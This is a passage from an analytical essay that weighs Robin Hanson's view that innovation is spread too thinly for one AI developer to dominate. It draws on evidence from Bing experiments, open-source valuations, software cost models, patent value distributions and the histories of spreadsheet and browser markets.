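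*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a successful experiment at Microsoft, where Kohavi ran experimentation. In 2012, an employee working on Bing suggested displaying ad headlines differently. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer noticed how little code it needed. The change took a few days to build and raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing's revenue-related changes together raise revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year, so this one idea was worth about six months to a little over a year of ordinary progress.

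Kohavi and Thomke nevertheless conclude that most progress online comes from hundreds or thousands of minor improvements. This is hard to reconcile with the 74.8%, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as minor. Bing's engineers propose about a thousand ideas a year, so the top 2% are about 20 ideas. That is far fewer than hundreds but many more than one, and almost all of them are small compared with Bing as a whole.

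Some large reported gains also disappear in bigger tests. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, retested a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of buttons raises clicks by 55%. In three new tests, each with about two million users or more, the estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and chance could explain all of them. Several of these researchers have reviewed thousands of experiments at large companies, and they say the effect is usually under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total. The average success added 0.3%, which implies about 20 successes.

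Kohavi and his co-authors also cite a collection of 1,001 tests with a median gain of 0.1% and a mean of 2.1%. Either a few enormous successes or a few mistakes like the 55% one would pull the mean that far above the median. The Bing estimates are more convincing because they allow for random error and exclude experiments that showed signs of technical faults. Azevedo's team also left out changes that affect only a small set of searches, such as those about basketball, so their sample contains ideas that apply to a fairly wide range of Bing searches. They warn against extending the result to newer products or other settings.

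Within Bing, the data count against Hanson's claim that most value lies in many small innovations, but they don't show that a lucky firm could get far ahead. Engineers at Bing are bad at guessing which ideas will work. In the one area where Azevedo's team had detailed records, the offline reviews that screened ideas before testing seemed to predict little about the results. When nobody can tell in advance which ideas will succeed, a firm finds more good ones mainly by trying more ideas, and a rival that tries as many can expect about as many successes. The final version of the study estimates that testing 20% more ideas of the same quality, on the same number of users, would raise the gains by 17%.

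The fat tail reduces any advantage large firms get from having more users to experiment on, because very valuable ideas are easy to detect even in smaller experiments. By the 2018 estimates, an experiment with one million users captures 75% of the value of one with 20 million. A search engine a twentieth of Bing's size could therefore find most of the same improvements, though it would earn less from each.

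### What it would take to replace free software

Bing's experiments measure changes to a product, while Hanson's assumption is about tools, including those that thousands of firms share. Much of that shared software is open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and modify its code. It is usually free, so its price doesn't show how much it is worth.

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to get around this in a Harvard Business School working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer, describes their method on his blog. They used data from companies that scan software products for outside components, covering tens of thousands of firms, and from scans of nearly nine million websites. For each widely used package, they counted the lines of code, estimated the hours needed to write it from scratch, and multiplied by programmers'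 wages. Rewriting every package once would cost $4.15 billion, with a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion depending on the assumptions. If every firm had to rewrite all the packages it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

People quote the second figure as the value of open source, but Whitacre (2024) objects to it in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*. Whitacre, who worked for a software company at the time, points out that if free software vanished, firms would not each rebuild it, because someone would write it once and sell it. An estimate along these lines in an appendix to the working paper comes to $177 million, about 50,000 times less than the headline figure. That is also less than the estimated cost of writing the code, so it is an unsatisfying measure of what users gain. We can't learn much about the total from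 either method when their results differ this much.

The method has a worse problem when it is used to relate cost to value. The $8.8 trillion is the sum, over all packages, of the cost of rebuilding each package times the number of firms that use it. A package that costs $100,000 to write and is used by 2,000 firms counts as $200 million of value, while one that costs $1 million and is used by as many firms counts as $2 billion, even if it is no more useful. Because value is calculated from cost, the two will be correlated whether or not costlier packages are more useful. If cost and number of firms were unrelated, and their logarithms had the same spread, the correlation between the logarithms of cost and value would still be 0.71. If the logarithm of the number of firms had twice the spread of the logarithm of cost, the correlation would be 0.45.

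The paper's best-known result is that about 3,000 programmers, 5% of those who contributed, account for 93% of the rebuilding cost and 96% of the value in use. According to a passage from the paper quoted in The Decoder's news report *Study*, this group contributed to a substantial number of packages, and the concentration is not just the result of a few very valuable ones. On this evidence, open-source work is much more concentrated among programmers than among tools. A firm that hired most of those 3,000 people would gain a lot of influence over future open-source work, though its rivals could still use the existing code for free.

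The figures leave out operating systems. They also cover only widely used packages, so they miss nearly all the failures. GitHub and similar sites hold vast numbers of programs that took somebody months to write and that nobody uses. A full distribution of costs and values would have to include these programs.

### What programs cost to write

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated the hours with COCOMO II, short for Constructive Cost Model, the kind of formula that Hanson planned to collect. The official account is USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), and the equation, as the *COCOMO Quick Reference* gives it, is

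effort = 2.94 × size^*E* × (effort multipliers)

Effort is in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. The multipliers adjust for conditions such as a tight schedule. The exponent *E* is 0.91 plus 0.01 times the sum of five ratings. The ratings cover how familiar the kind of program is, how flexible the requirements are, how well the team works together, how well it has dealt with the main design risks, and how mature its methods are.

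With average ratings, *E* is about 1.10. If the multipliers are all 1, a program of 10,000 lines takes 37 person-months and one of 100,000 lines takes about 465, so ten times the code needs 12.6 times the work. That factor rises to 16.8 with the worst ratings and falls to 9.4 with all five ratings "very high", so a large, well-run project can take slightly less work per line than a small one. An older calibration in the *COCOMO Reference Manual* starts the exponent at 1.01, which rules out such savings. For most teams, larger programs take somewhat more work per line, which slightly favours many small programs over one big one.

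Hanson is interested in how cost falls with the number of earlier attempts at a problem, and the familiarity rating is relevant to this. In a 100,000-line program, moving from "very high" to "very low" familiarity raises the effort by only about 26%. But the formula takes the size of the finished program as given. In research, most of the effort may go into code that people write, try and throw away, which a count of the finished program's lines would miss.

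COCOMO gives a central estimate, and the costs of real projects differ widely from their estimates. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half the records came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 organisations that agreed to share them, out of 367 the researchers approached. The median project cost $0.9 million and the mean was $14.7 million. One project cost $8.7 billion, about 15% of the sample's total cost.

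If these costs follow a lognormal distribution, a mean 16 times the median implies a σ of about 2.4, compared with 1.5 in the previous section's illustrative model. The most expensive 1% of projects would then account for about half of all spending. Many of these projects installed or adapted business systems for one organisation, so they aren't quite tools in Hanson's sense. Still, they suggest that software costs are more unequal than in that model.

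The study focused mainly on overruns, measured as the ratio of actual to estimated cost. The median was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, overruns followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.3. (Flyvbjerg et al. report 2.3 because their convention adds one.) Parts of the far tail were heavier still. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The full picture is likely to be worse, because organisations willing to share their records probably manage projects better than most, and the data exclude cancelled projects.

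Flyvbjerg and his colleagues attribute the overruns to dependencies between components. They simulated systems in which a fault in one component could force changes in those connected to it, and these chain reactions produced the same pattern of many small overruns and a few huge ones. This is Hanson's "tangled" network of tasks, applied to costs. If the pattern holds for systems of much wider scope, their builders will often be unable to predict the cost of the next part to within a factor of several.

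### Long waits and big jumps in algorithms

Progress in algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs use, seems to fit Hanson's picture less well than progress almost anywhere else in software. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family consists of the algorithms that solve one problem, such as sorting a list. Around half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had found a method whose number of steps no longer grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

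Most algorithm families had only one or two improvements after the original algorithm, with an average of 1.44. Decades often passed between improvements, while computer chips improved fairly smoothly over the same period. Some improvements were large and close together. In 1971, the best method for arranging data in an optimal search tree went from taking exponential time to taking a number of steps proportional to the cube of the problem's size, and then to slightly more than proportional to the size itself. For problems with a million items, the median algorithm family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware.

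However, Sherry and Thompson's method of counting exaggerates the jumps, because they recorded an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows as problems get larger. Their data leave out a change that makes an existing algorithm run twice as fast, as well as a hundred changes that each make it 5% faster. The study is good evidence that big jumps occur, but it doesn't measure what share of all progress they make up.

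It is more useful for judging how widely an improvement helps. Each of those improvements helped with one problem, and a large program relies on many algorithms. Even very general ideas may help less widely than their fame suggests. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have sped up work on hard problems by accepting slightly wrong answers. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a list of stops. Solving it exactly for one list of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, whereas an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

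*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examined 118 important problems and found that only about a fifth had benefited from approximation. At any particular problem size and tolerance for error, 85% to 90% of the problems showed no noticeable gain. The gains that did occur were usually enormous. Approximation is also more of a strategy than a tool, since researchers had to invent a separate algorithm for each problem. These results support one half of Hanson's argument and weigh against the other. The innovations are very lumpy for the problems they solve, but even this celebrated general idea has not helped with most problems.

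### A few per cent of a very large number

Economists have found similar inequality in the value of inventions. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared several sets of innovations and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reproduces Ariel Pakes's 1986 estimates, in which the less valuable half of patents held 2% of the total value in France, 3% in Britain and 7% in Germany.

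The table compares these results with Bing's. For patents and for Scherer and Harhoff's samples, the exponent is the value that would give the top cases their observed share under a simple Pareto distribution.

| Innovations | Top cases | Share of total value | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested on Bing | 2% | 74.8% | 1.15 to 1.31 (estimated directly) |
| French patents | 10% | 69% | 1.19 |
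| British patents | 10% | 56% | 1.34 |
| German patents | 10% | 47% | 1.48 |
| Scherer and Harhoff's samples | 10% | 48% to 93% | 1.03 to 1.47 |

All these exponents lie between 1 and 1.5, which is low enough that the typical innovation contributes very little. With an exponent of 1.31, the top 5% of innovations account for half the value. If Hanson means that ordinary innovations supply most of the value, he is wrong about nearly every set of innovations measured this way.

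But his argument about concentration requires only a weaker claim, which the same numbers support better. Five per cent of Bing's ideas in a year is about 50 ideas, all belonging to one firm, while five per cent of ten million innovations across an economy is half a million, from a great many firms. With an exponent of 1.31, the most valuable of 10,000 tools would typically account for about 3.5% of the total value, and the most valuable of ten million for about 0.7%. So a small minority of innovations can supply most of the value without any single one mattering much to the whole. However, this stops being true at an exponent of 1, and the estimates are uncomfortably close to that. For one of Bing's measures, the estimate was below 1.

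Fat tails also weaken Hanson's comparison between firms and nations. If firms' fortunes are independent, combining 100 times as many of them should make growth ten times steadier. But that assumes a finite variance, which a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 2 doesn't have. With an exponent of 1.31, combining 100 times as many innovations makes the total only about three times steadier in relative terms. Scherer and Harhoff likewise warned that even a very large portfolio of projects leaves substantial risk that investors cannot diversify away. A nation still grows more steadily than a firm, but not by as much as a finite variance would imply.

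All of this assumes that each innovation has a fixed value that doesn't depend on the others, which is often false. One reader of Hanson's blog offered the atomic bomb as a counterexample. Many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until, together, they suddenly produced 22 kilotons, so it makes little sense to credit the value to any one of them.

Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025) present a more direct challenge in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, a study of what firms built on top of the web and smartphones. They distinguish incremental inventions, which improve an existing business a little at low cost and low risk, from novel ones, which introduce new products at high cost and with uncertain results. Putting a local newspaper's articles online is an incremental invention. The team classified 2,400 leading websites and phone apps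 from 2013, according to Greenstein's account of the work in Digitopoly, *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025).

Incremental invention was spread more widely across firms, industries and regions. But novel invention produced the most value in total, and its rare successes were the largest, so value stayed concentrated in a few industries, regions and firms. Hanson's description therefore fits the number of innovations in this part of the software economy, but not their value. The sample consists of leaders in two young, fast-growing markets, where new products are likely to matter most. Hanson's account may better fit older industries, where firms mostly use software to improve their existing work.

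### Hanson's citation test

Hanson knew that evidence about innovation in general might not apply to AI, and he proposed a way to check in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He and Yudkowsky were arguing about Go programs, especially AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. Hanson answered that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of the whole distribution of advances, just as one big earthquake hardly changes our estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

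He is right about single events when the tail is fat, but the same reasoning weakens his own argument. Most samples from a fat-tailed distribution contain no extremely large values, so a long run of modest advances is weak evidence that no huge advance is coming. Anyone who judges AI by its record so far has this problem, whichever side they are on.

Hanson's test avoids it by looking at thousands of papers at once. The test relies on a finding he also cited to AI Impacts, that most disciplines followed roughly the same lognormal curve once researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. He would change his mind if citations in recent machine learning turned out to be lumpier than that, but he expected they would not be.

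Within days, Hanson raised an objection to his own test, which was that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose the best idea in one field is twice as important as the second best, and in another field a thousand times as important. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most, the second best somewhat less, and so on, the two fields' citation curves will be identical and the test will show no difference. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and asked for clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields.

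The figures for patents and innovations are some evidence that value is lumpier in some fields than in others. The top tenth's share of value ranged from 48% to 93% across Scherer and Harhoff's samples, whereas normalised citation curves hardly vary. The comparison is imperfect because the samples differ in how value was measured as well as in the kind of innovation. But if the lumpiness of value varies and that of citations doesn't, citations are not a good gauge of value. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents by subject would be more relevant. Until someone makes that comparison for AI, a normal citation curve in machine learning should reassure us only a little.

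### Are the expensive tools the valuable ones?

The evidence is weakest for the correlation between cost and value, which mattered a lot in the previous section. None of these studies measures both cost and value independently for the same set of tools.

Kohavi and Thomke come closest, with anecdotes. Besides the ad headlines, they describe a change that made Hotmail open in a new tab when users clicked on it from Microsoft's MSN home page. It took a few lines of code and raised those users' clicks on the home page by 8.9%. By contrast, Microsoft spent more than $25 million showing Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's search results, with almost no effect on use or revenue. Kohavi and Thomke say that people commonly expect a bigger investment to have a bigger impact, but that this rarely happens online.

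They chose these cases for being surprising, and a list of surprises will always make the correlation look low. But in another of their examples, Microsoft deliberately slowed Bing down for some users and learned that every tenth of a second of delay cost 0.6% of revenue, so a speed-up of that size was worth $18 million a year. Managers could then decide how many engineers to put on the problem. When more effort predictably makes software faster, as it did here, cost and value probably rise together.

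Bresnahan and his co-authors also link high cost with high value, since the largest successes came from the expensive, novel kind of invention. But the difference in cost comes from their model of how firms choose, while the data they collected concern value. They also studied leading websites and apps, which leaves out the many novel products that cost a lot and failed. Studying only successes can make expensive inventions look valuable even if most of them lose money.

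Most of the available data probably overstates the correlation between cost and value because it leaves out failures. Projects that turn out expensive and worthless tend to get cancelled, and Flyvbjerg and his colleagues could not include those. Overruns also weaken the correlation among projects that survive, since a project that costs ten times its budget because of tangled components is usually worth no more to its owner than if it had stayed on budget. But few managers approve a large budget unless they expect a large return, which creates some correlation among the projects that go ahead, as long as the managers' forecasts are better than chance.

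Most plausibly, cost and value are only weakly related among small changes to a mature product but rise together somewhat across whole products, since a program that does more usually takes more code. Nobody can yet say how closely they rise together. Flyvbjerg's team asked organisations for estimated and actual benefits as well as costs, the kind of record Hanson's project needed, but their article deals with cost, schedule and effort.

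The unknown correlation between cost and value matters even more if costs are as unequal as they were in that sample. If σ is 2.4 for both cost and value, and builders know in advance which tools offer the most value for their cost, the first tenth of total spending would buy 98% of the value at a correlation of zero, about 86% at 0.5, and about 41% at 0.9. The correlation matters less when builders have less foresight, and Bing's engineers had far less than this calculation assumes.

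## Have software markets been dominated by single firms?

Single firms have often dominated individual product categories, but the software industry as a whole has been much less concentrated. The leading spreadsheet or word processor has tended to take about half or more of the sales in its category, even when dozens of firms sold competent alternatives. Across the whole world software market in 1992, IBM had 31.9%, Fujitsu 9.9% and Microsoft 8.3%, according to *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (1995) by Martin Campbell-Kelly, a historian of computing. Some of IBM's customers had little choice but to buy its software, because its mainframe computers needed its operating software. Microsoft later became the main target of US antitrust lawyers, but it still made no more than 10% of all software sales, according to Campbell-Kelly's encyclopedia article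 *Software Industry*.

Hanson expects no AI developer to get far ahead, because most innovations are small. His conclusion follows only if a firm needs a large innovation to dominate a market, but most firms that dominated software markets didn't need one.

### Copies, networks and bundles

A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. By Campbell-Kelly's figures, Lotus spent about $1 million developing its spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, and sold 850,000 copies in eighteen months, or about $1.20 of development cost per copy. A rival that spent as much and sold a hundredth as many would have had to recover about $118 per copy. Entry also became more expensive as products matured. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, had about 10,000 instructions, while later versions of 1-2-3 had about 400,000 lines of code. Forty times as much code takes about 58 times as much work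 at COCOMO's average exponent.

Network effects give the leader a further advantage. They occur when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, uses the fax machine as the standard example. Suppose file sharing is worth $2 to a buyer for each 1% of users they can share with. A challenger with 20% of users is then worth $120 less for sharing than a leader with 80%, and buyers will choose the leader even if they think the challenger is otherwise $100 better. Once the challenger has more than 25% of users, its quality outweighs its smaller network, and the market should "tip" quickly in its favour. If the two programs can read each other's files, the leader no longer has this advantage.

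Users who switch also lose the work they have put into the old product. Many businesses had written macros, small programs that automate repeated steps in a spreadsheet, and a rival spreadsheet might not run them. Some competitors made their programs run Lotus macros, and Lotus sued several of them. Lotus forced one of them, Borland, to remove the feature. Borland won on appeal, but by then Microsoft had overtaken both companies.

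Bundling means selling several products together for less than they cost separately. If Word costs $200 alone and $250 with Excel, anyone who wants Word can add Excel for $50. A rival whose spreadsheet is worth $30 more than Excel to that buyer can charge at most $80. Gandal, Markovich and Riordan (2018), in *Ain't it "suite"?*, estimated what firms gained from office suites, using sales of Windows software from 1992 to 1998. People who valued a word processor highly also tended to value a spreadsheet highly, with a correlation of about 0.5. In their simulations, introducing a suite at that correlation raised profits by 75% to 80%, and buyers gained too, but by less. These percentages are rough because the model rests on 62 observations and many of its coefficients are not statistically significant.

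### From VisiCalc to Excel

VisiCalc went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. It reportedly cost $500 to launch, and by 1983 its publisher, VisiCorp, had annual revenue of $40 million. Many people bought an Apple II just to run it. Of all the innovations in this market, VisiCalc should have been the most likely to produce a lasting leader.

VisiCalc's lead lasted about four years. Mitch Kapor, who founded Lotus, had worked for VisiCorp as a freelance developer and knew how to build such a program. Lotus released 1-2-3 for IBM's new personal computer in January 1983, with a launch campaign that reportedly cost $2.5 million. By October, 1-2-3 was outselling VisiCalc. Reviewers thought it was clearly better, but Campbell-Kelly considers distribution probably the greatest barrier for new firms, since about 35,000 products were competing for some 200 places on a typical computer shop's shelves.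 Lotus spent only 2.2% of its revenue on research and development in 1983, while two older and less successful software firms spent 12% and 13%. Rapidly growing sales would have pushed Lotus's percentage down, so the low figure doesn't prove that research was unimportant.

Lotus then led for nearly a decade. In 1991 it still took 66% of spreadsheet revenue and Microsoft took 19%, according to Gandal and colleagues. By then its product had not been the best available for several years. Microsoft released Excel for IBM-compatible computers in late 1987. In *Major Markets*, Liebowitz and Margolis collected magazine reviews from the period and found that most reviewers preferred Excel almost immediately. Over ten years, Excel won 28 reviews or user polls and Lotus's 1-2-3 won one, according to an account of their work published by the Independent Institute.

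A change of platform ended Lotus's lead. Excel needed Windows, which did not catch on until Microsoft released version 3.0 in May 1990. Lotus had bet on OS/2, a rival operating system on which IBM reportedly spent $1 billion, and had no Windows version of 1-2-3 ready. WordPerfect, the leading word-processor company, had no Windows version of its program ready either. *Windows Tips Software Firms' Power Balance*, a 1990 press report, described both firms losing new customers as a result. By 1992 Excel had passed 1-2-3 in a ranking by readers of the magazine *PC World*.

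Leadership in word processors changed in much the same way, though without an invention comparable to VisiCalc. In 1984 WordStar had 23% of the market and WordPerfect had 1%. By 1989 WordPerfect was very successful and WordStar had almost disappeared. WordPerfect had 48% of word-processor revenue in 1991, about twice Microsoft's share, but then lost its lead to Word on Windows.

Bundling came too late to start Microsoft's rise in spreadsheets, since its first well-integrated suite appeared in early 1994. But it probably made the new lead harder to reverse. In the last quarter of 1995, Microsoft took $753 million of the $828 million spent on office suites, or 91%, according to Dataquest's *Worldwide Office Suite Market Grew 57 Percent in 1995* (1996). Novell, which by then owned WordPerfect, took $12 million.

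Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the better product won, and they doubt that network effects mattered much. Excel's share rose steadily, but in a tipping market its growth would have sped up once it became popular enough. Gandal and his co-authors describe the main programs as essentially compatible by then, so users of different brands could share files. *Software Industry*, by contrast, attributes the dominance of single products mainly to network effects, which only a major change in the computing environment can overcome, and then only for a while.

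Excel's steady rise is decent evidence against strong network effects, but it doesn't show that better software wins quickly. Lotus 1-2-3 kept its lead for about four years after reviewers had turned against it. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute the delay to switching costs, since users who expected the next version of 1-2-3 to catch up had good reason to wait. They also argue that Excel would have won on any graphical system because Microsoft had learned from making it for the Macintosh. That is plausible, but Excel's merits are hard to separate from the advantage of Microsoft also writing Windows.

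Explanations like these are easy to construct once the result is known. In *History of the software industry* (Alberts, van den Bogaard and colleagues, 2005), two reviewers of Campbell-Kelly's book complain that he credits one firm's success to its founder's genius, another's to better technology and a third's to arriving first. The record of which products and companies led, and when, is more reliable. Of the five best-selling business programs of 1983, only the database program dBase still led its market in 1990, and the four leading companies of the mid-1990s had all been minor in 1983.

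### Browsers and databases

Netscape, founded in 1994, grew into a billion-dollar company in two years by selling software for the web. One of its founders, Marc Andreessen, had helped write an earlier browser, Mosaic, at the University of Illinois. From 1996, Microsoft's Internet Explorer quickly took most of the market, mainly because Microsoft supplied it free with Windows. Google released Chrome in 2008, and it later displaced Internet Explorer. Most of Chrome's code is open source, and since 2020 Microsoft has built its own browser, Edge, on the same code. Free access to the code has made it much cheaper to offer a competing browser, but Chrome still leads the market.

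In databases, too, the inventor did not become the leader. In the early 1970s, researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, developed relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Oracle, founded in 1977, was among the start-ups that first sold the technology, and it outgrew all its competitors. It was still one of the three largest software companies around 2000.

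The German firm SAP is a better example of an innovator that kept its lead. In the early 1980s it invented enterprise resource planning, in which one system replaces a company's many separate business programs. By 2000 several American firms sold similar systems, but none had caught up. Campbell-Kelly says rivals find it extremely difficult to imitate a program that has evolved over years, and that corporate buyers care more about reliability than price. In the earlier formula, lead = (*f* − *g*) × *d*, the copying delay *d* was short for spreadsheets and long for SAP's systems. Originality explains the difference less well, since VisiCalc was at least as original as anything SAP sold.

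### How rivals catch up

Programmers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. In the late 1950s the System Development Corporation employed 700 programmers on an American air-defence system, when the whole country had an estimated 1,200. Many soon left for better-paid work, and in the 1960s almost every major American software firm was said to employ some of them. The founders of one of the first independent software companies had worked at IBM, as had a founder of Computer Sciences Corporation, which became one of the largest.

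Open standards let rivals make products that work together, but they can also help whoever controls the part that stays closed. Other manufacturers could copy IBM's personal computer, and IBM-compatible machines soon made up nine-tenths of the market. Those manufacturers could not legally copy Microsoft's operating system, MS-DOS, so Microsoft collected between $10 and $50 on each machine. IBM had created the standard, but Microsoft earned the steadier income from it, which paid for new products such as Excel.

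Imitation also limits what a dominant firm can charge. Spreadsheet makers received about $50 per copy in 1997, over 80% less than in 1988, even though Excel had become the clear leader by then. In this case, users got much of the benefit of the dominant product.

No firm can dominate a market by selling copies of a single product if customers need different programs. The market for custom software has never been very concentrated. People in the trade used to say that anyone could start such a company with a coding pad and a pencil. Around 2000, the United States had several thousand of these companies, averaging fewer than a dozen staff.

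### What limits the size of a firm

Hanson's *An Outside View of AI Control* attributes the uneven sizes of firms and industries mostly to network effects and to economies of scale and scope (the savings from making more of one product or several products together), rather than to innovation. Hanson allows that innovation may be modestly lumpy within an industry, but not across a whole sector of the economy.

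Hanson argued in a 2019 post on AI services that outside suppliers usually do better than a firm's own staff, except on work that needs tight coordination or that contracts can't cover. He thinks this keeps firms from growing ever larger. Economists call the choice between doing work in-house and using a supplier "make versus buy". A restaurant, for instance, cooks its own food but buys its electricity. Hanson says this limit is why most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He blames some of the size of technology companies on policy, including the fixed cost of complying with regulation, taxes and rules that apply to trade between firms but not within them, and incentives to pool patents.

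The make-versus-buy argument implies a limit on how many different things a firm does, but not on how many customers it serves. A company could buy its computers, cleaning and legal advice from outsiders and still sell the same program to everyone in the world. Microsoft's market share in spreadsheets is therefore consistent with the argument, which gives no reason to expect several spreadsheet makers of similar size.

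Firms may also have an incentive to make more of their own software. *Information Technology and Industry Concentration* (Bessen 2017) reports that custom programs, including those that organisations wrote for themselves, made up 73% of American software investment in 2014. *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen 2021) reports that firms spent $234 billion on such software in 2019, and that the industries of the big technology companies employed only about 4% of software developers. A restaurant gains little over its competitors by buying a standard payment system, because they can buy the same one. Walmart's logistics software gives it lower costs and a wider range of goods, and competitors can't simply buy a copy.

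Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, tested this by comparing industries outside the computer sector. He used the share of workers who develop software to estimate how heavily each industry relied on its own systems. Industries with a larger share of developers were more concentrated, and their concentration rose faster between 2002 and 2007. Because large, concentrated industries might hire more programmers anyway, he also used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of software on concentration. He concludes that proprietary systems account for most of the growth in concentration.

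Leading firms also seem to keep their positions longer. According to Bessen, quoted in EnterpriseAM, the chance that a firm among the four largest in its industry would lose its place within four years fell from over 20% to around 10%. A typical firm would stay in the top four for about 12 years if the chance held steady at 20%, and about 26 years at 10%.

### Larger firms in unchanged industries

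Measures of concentration across the economy disagree, because they count different things.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all US sales made by the largest 1% of firms | About 60% (1960s) | About 80% (2020) |
| Average share of sales held by an industry's top four US firms | 35.0% (2002) | 34.7% (2022) |
| US industries in which the top four hold at least 70% of sales | 9% (2002) | 8% (2022) |

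The first row comes from NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), which summarizes research by Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann. Their paper, *Business Concentration around the World* (2026), reports that the concentration of sales, profits and capital rose over the past century in most of the ten economies studied, both overall and within industries. But employment was different. In the United States, the largest 1% of employers have had roughly half of all jobs throughout the period, according to *The Growth of Big Business, 1900-2020* (2026). Large firms have grown mainly by selling more per worker, as one would expect if they rely increasingly on software and other capital.

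This is a problem for Hanson's claim that people have always overestimated how large firms would become. They did overestimate it, but the trend has still been upward for a century. But the United States has several million firms, so the top 1% includes tens of thousands. Even if those firms make 80% of sales, the economy is far from being dominated by a few giants, as Marx and Engels expected it would be.

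The other two rows come from *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?*, a report by the think tank American Action Forum that used the latest US economic census to argue against the Biden administration's antitrust policy. *Still Insignificant* (2025), by the think tank ITIF, used the same census and found that the top four firms held 80% or more of sales in only 42 of 889 industries. The average in the table doesn't show some of the change because the census revises its list of industries. Among industries that appeared in both 2002 and 2022, the top four's share rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

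The census figures also complicate Bessen's account. The average top-four share rose to 36.8% in 2007, at the end of the period he studied, and has fallen since. If proprietary software steadily makes industries more concentrated, the share should have kept rising after 2007 unless something else offset the effect. The census also provides very little information about product markets like those described above, because it puts all software publishers in a single industry. One company could sell every spreadsheet program in the country without making that industry look concentrated.

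Both sets of figures can be right if large firms have spread into more industries. A company that expands from one industry into ten, and takes 5% of sales in each, increases the largest firms' share of the whole economy without joining the top four in any industry. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues found that information technology helps large firms expand this way by letting them repeat their procedures across more sites, markets and lines of business.

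### A large share of a small market

A firm's share of the economy is its share of a market multiplied by that market's share of the economy. Microsoft took 89% of the money spent on office suites in 1995, but that market was worth about $3 billion in a world economy of roughly $31 trillion. Microsoft's suite revenue was less than 0.01% of world output.

A software company had to win one market after another to become much larger, and few could. In 1987 the head of Ashton-Tate, which made dBase, called personal-computer software "an orderly oligopoly" in which three big firms prospered in separate segments, according to *Microcomputer Software Field Is Narrowing to Three*. VisiCorp spent its spreadsheet profits on a word processor, a database and a $10 million graphical interface, all of which failed. IBM had written some of the world's largest programs but knew little about selling to consumers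 or designing software that ordinary people enjoyed using. Even Microsoft lost to competitors in personal finance software and online services, as the Independent Institute notes.

An AI that could do most kinds of mental work would weaken this limit. Its market would be far larger, since pay for work makes up more than half of national income in most rich countries. If AI did work equal to half the economy's output, a developer with the share that Lotus had of spreadsheets in 1991 would supply a third of that output. The developer might also need fewer new skills to enter each market, because the AI could learn them. Custom software remained split among thousands of small firms because a program written for one client was of little use to the next, but copies of one general AI system could work for every client.

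Hanson's reply is Conway's law, the observation that programs tend to reflect the structure of the organisations that make them. He expects that software doing most of the world's jobs could still be divided into recognisable firms, professions and industries. But Conway's law is based on organisations so far, and a company that sold one general system to every industry would be a different kind.

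Supplying a third of the economy's output would not necessarily mean collecting a third of its income. If competition cut the price of AI as sharply as it cut the price of spreadsheets, most of the gains would go to users. The cost of running AI also makes it harder for one firm to serve everyone. When customers abandoned Lotus, Microsoft could supply all of them at almost no extra cost. Liebowitz and Margolis give this as one reason Borland's spreadsheet, the third choice, gained so little. An AI developer needs more chips and electricity for each new customer, so a leader that ran short of either would have to raise prices or leave some customers to rivals.

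## Is today's AI a collection of tools or one general system?

Software companies had to win one market at a time, but a single AI model in 2026 can draft letters, fill in spreadsheets and repair other people's programs. If a few general discoveries produced that breadth, AI has departed from the pattern of ordinary software, as Hanson's critics predicted. But the breadth may instead come from many separate pieces of work combined in one product, in which case his account still holds, although the product looks unlike earlier software.

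### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and were trained on the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games, and it reached a superhuman level after three days of training.

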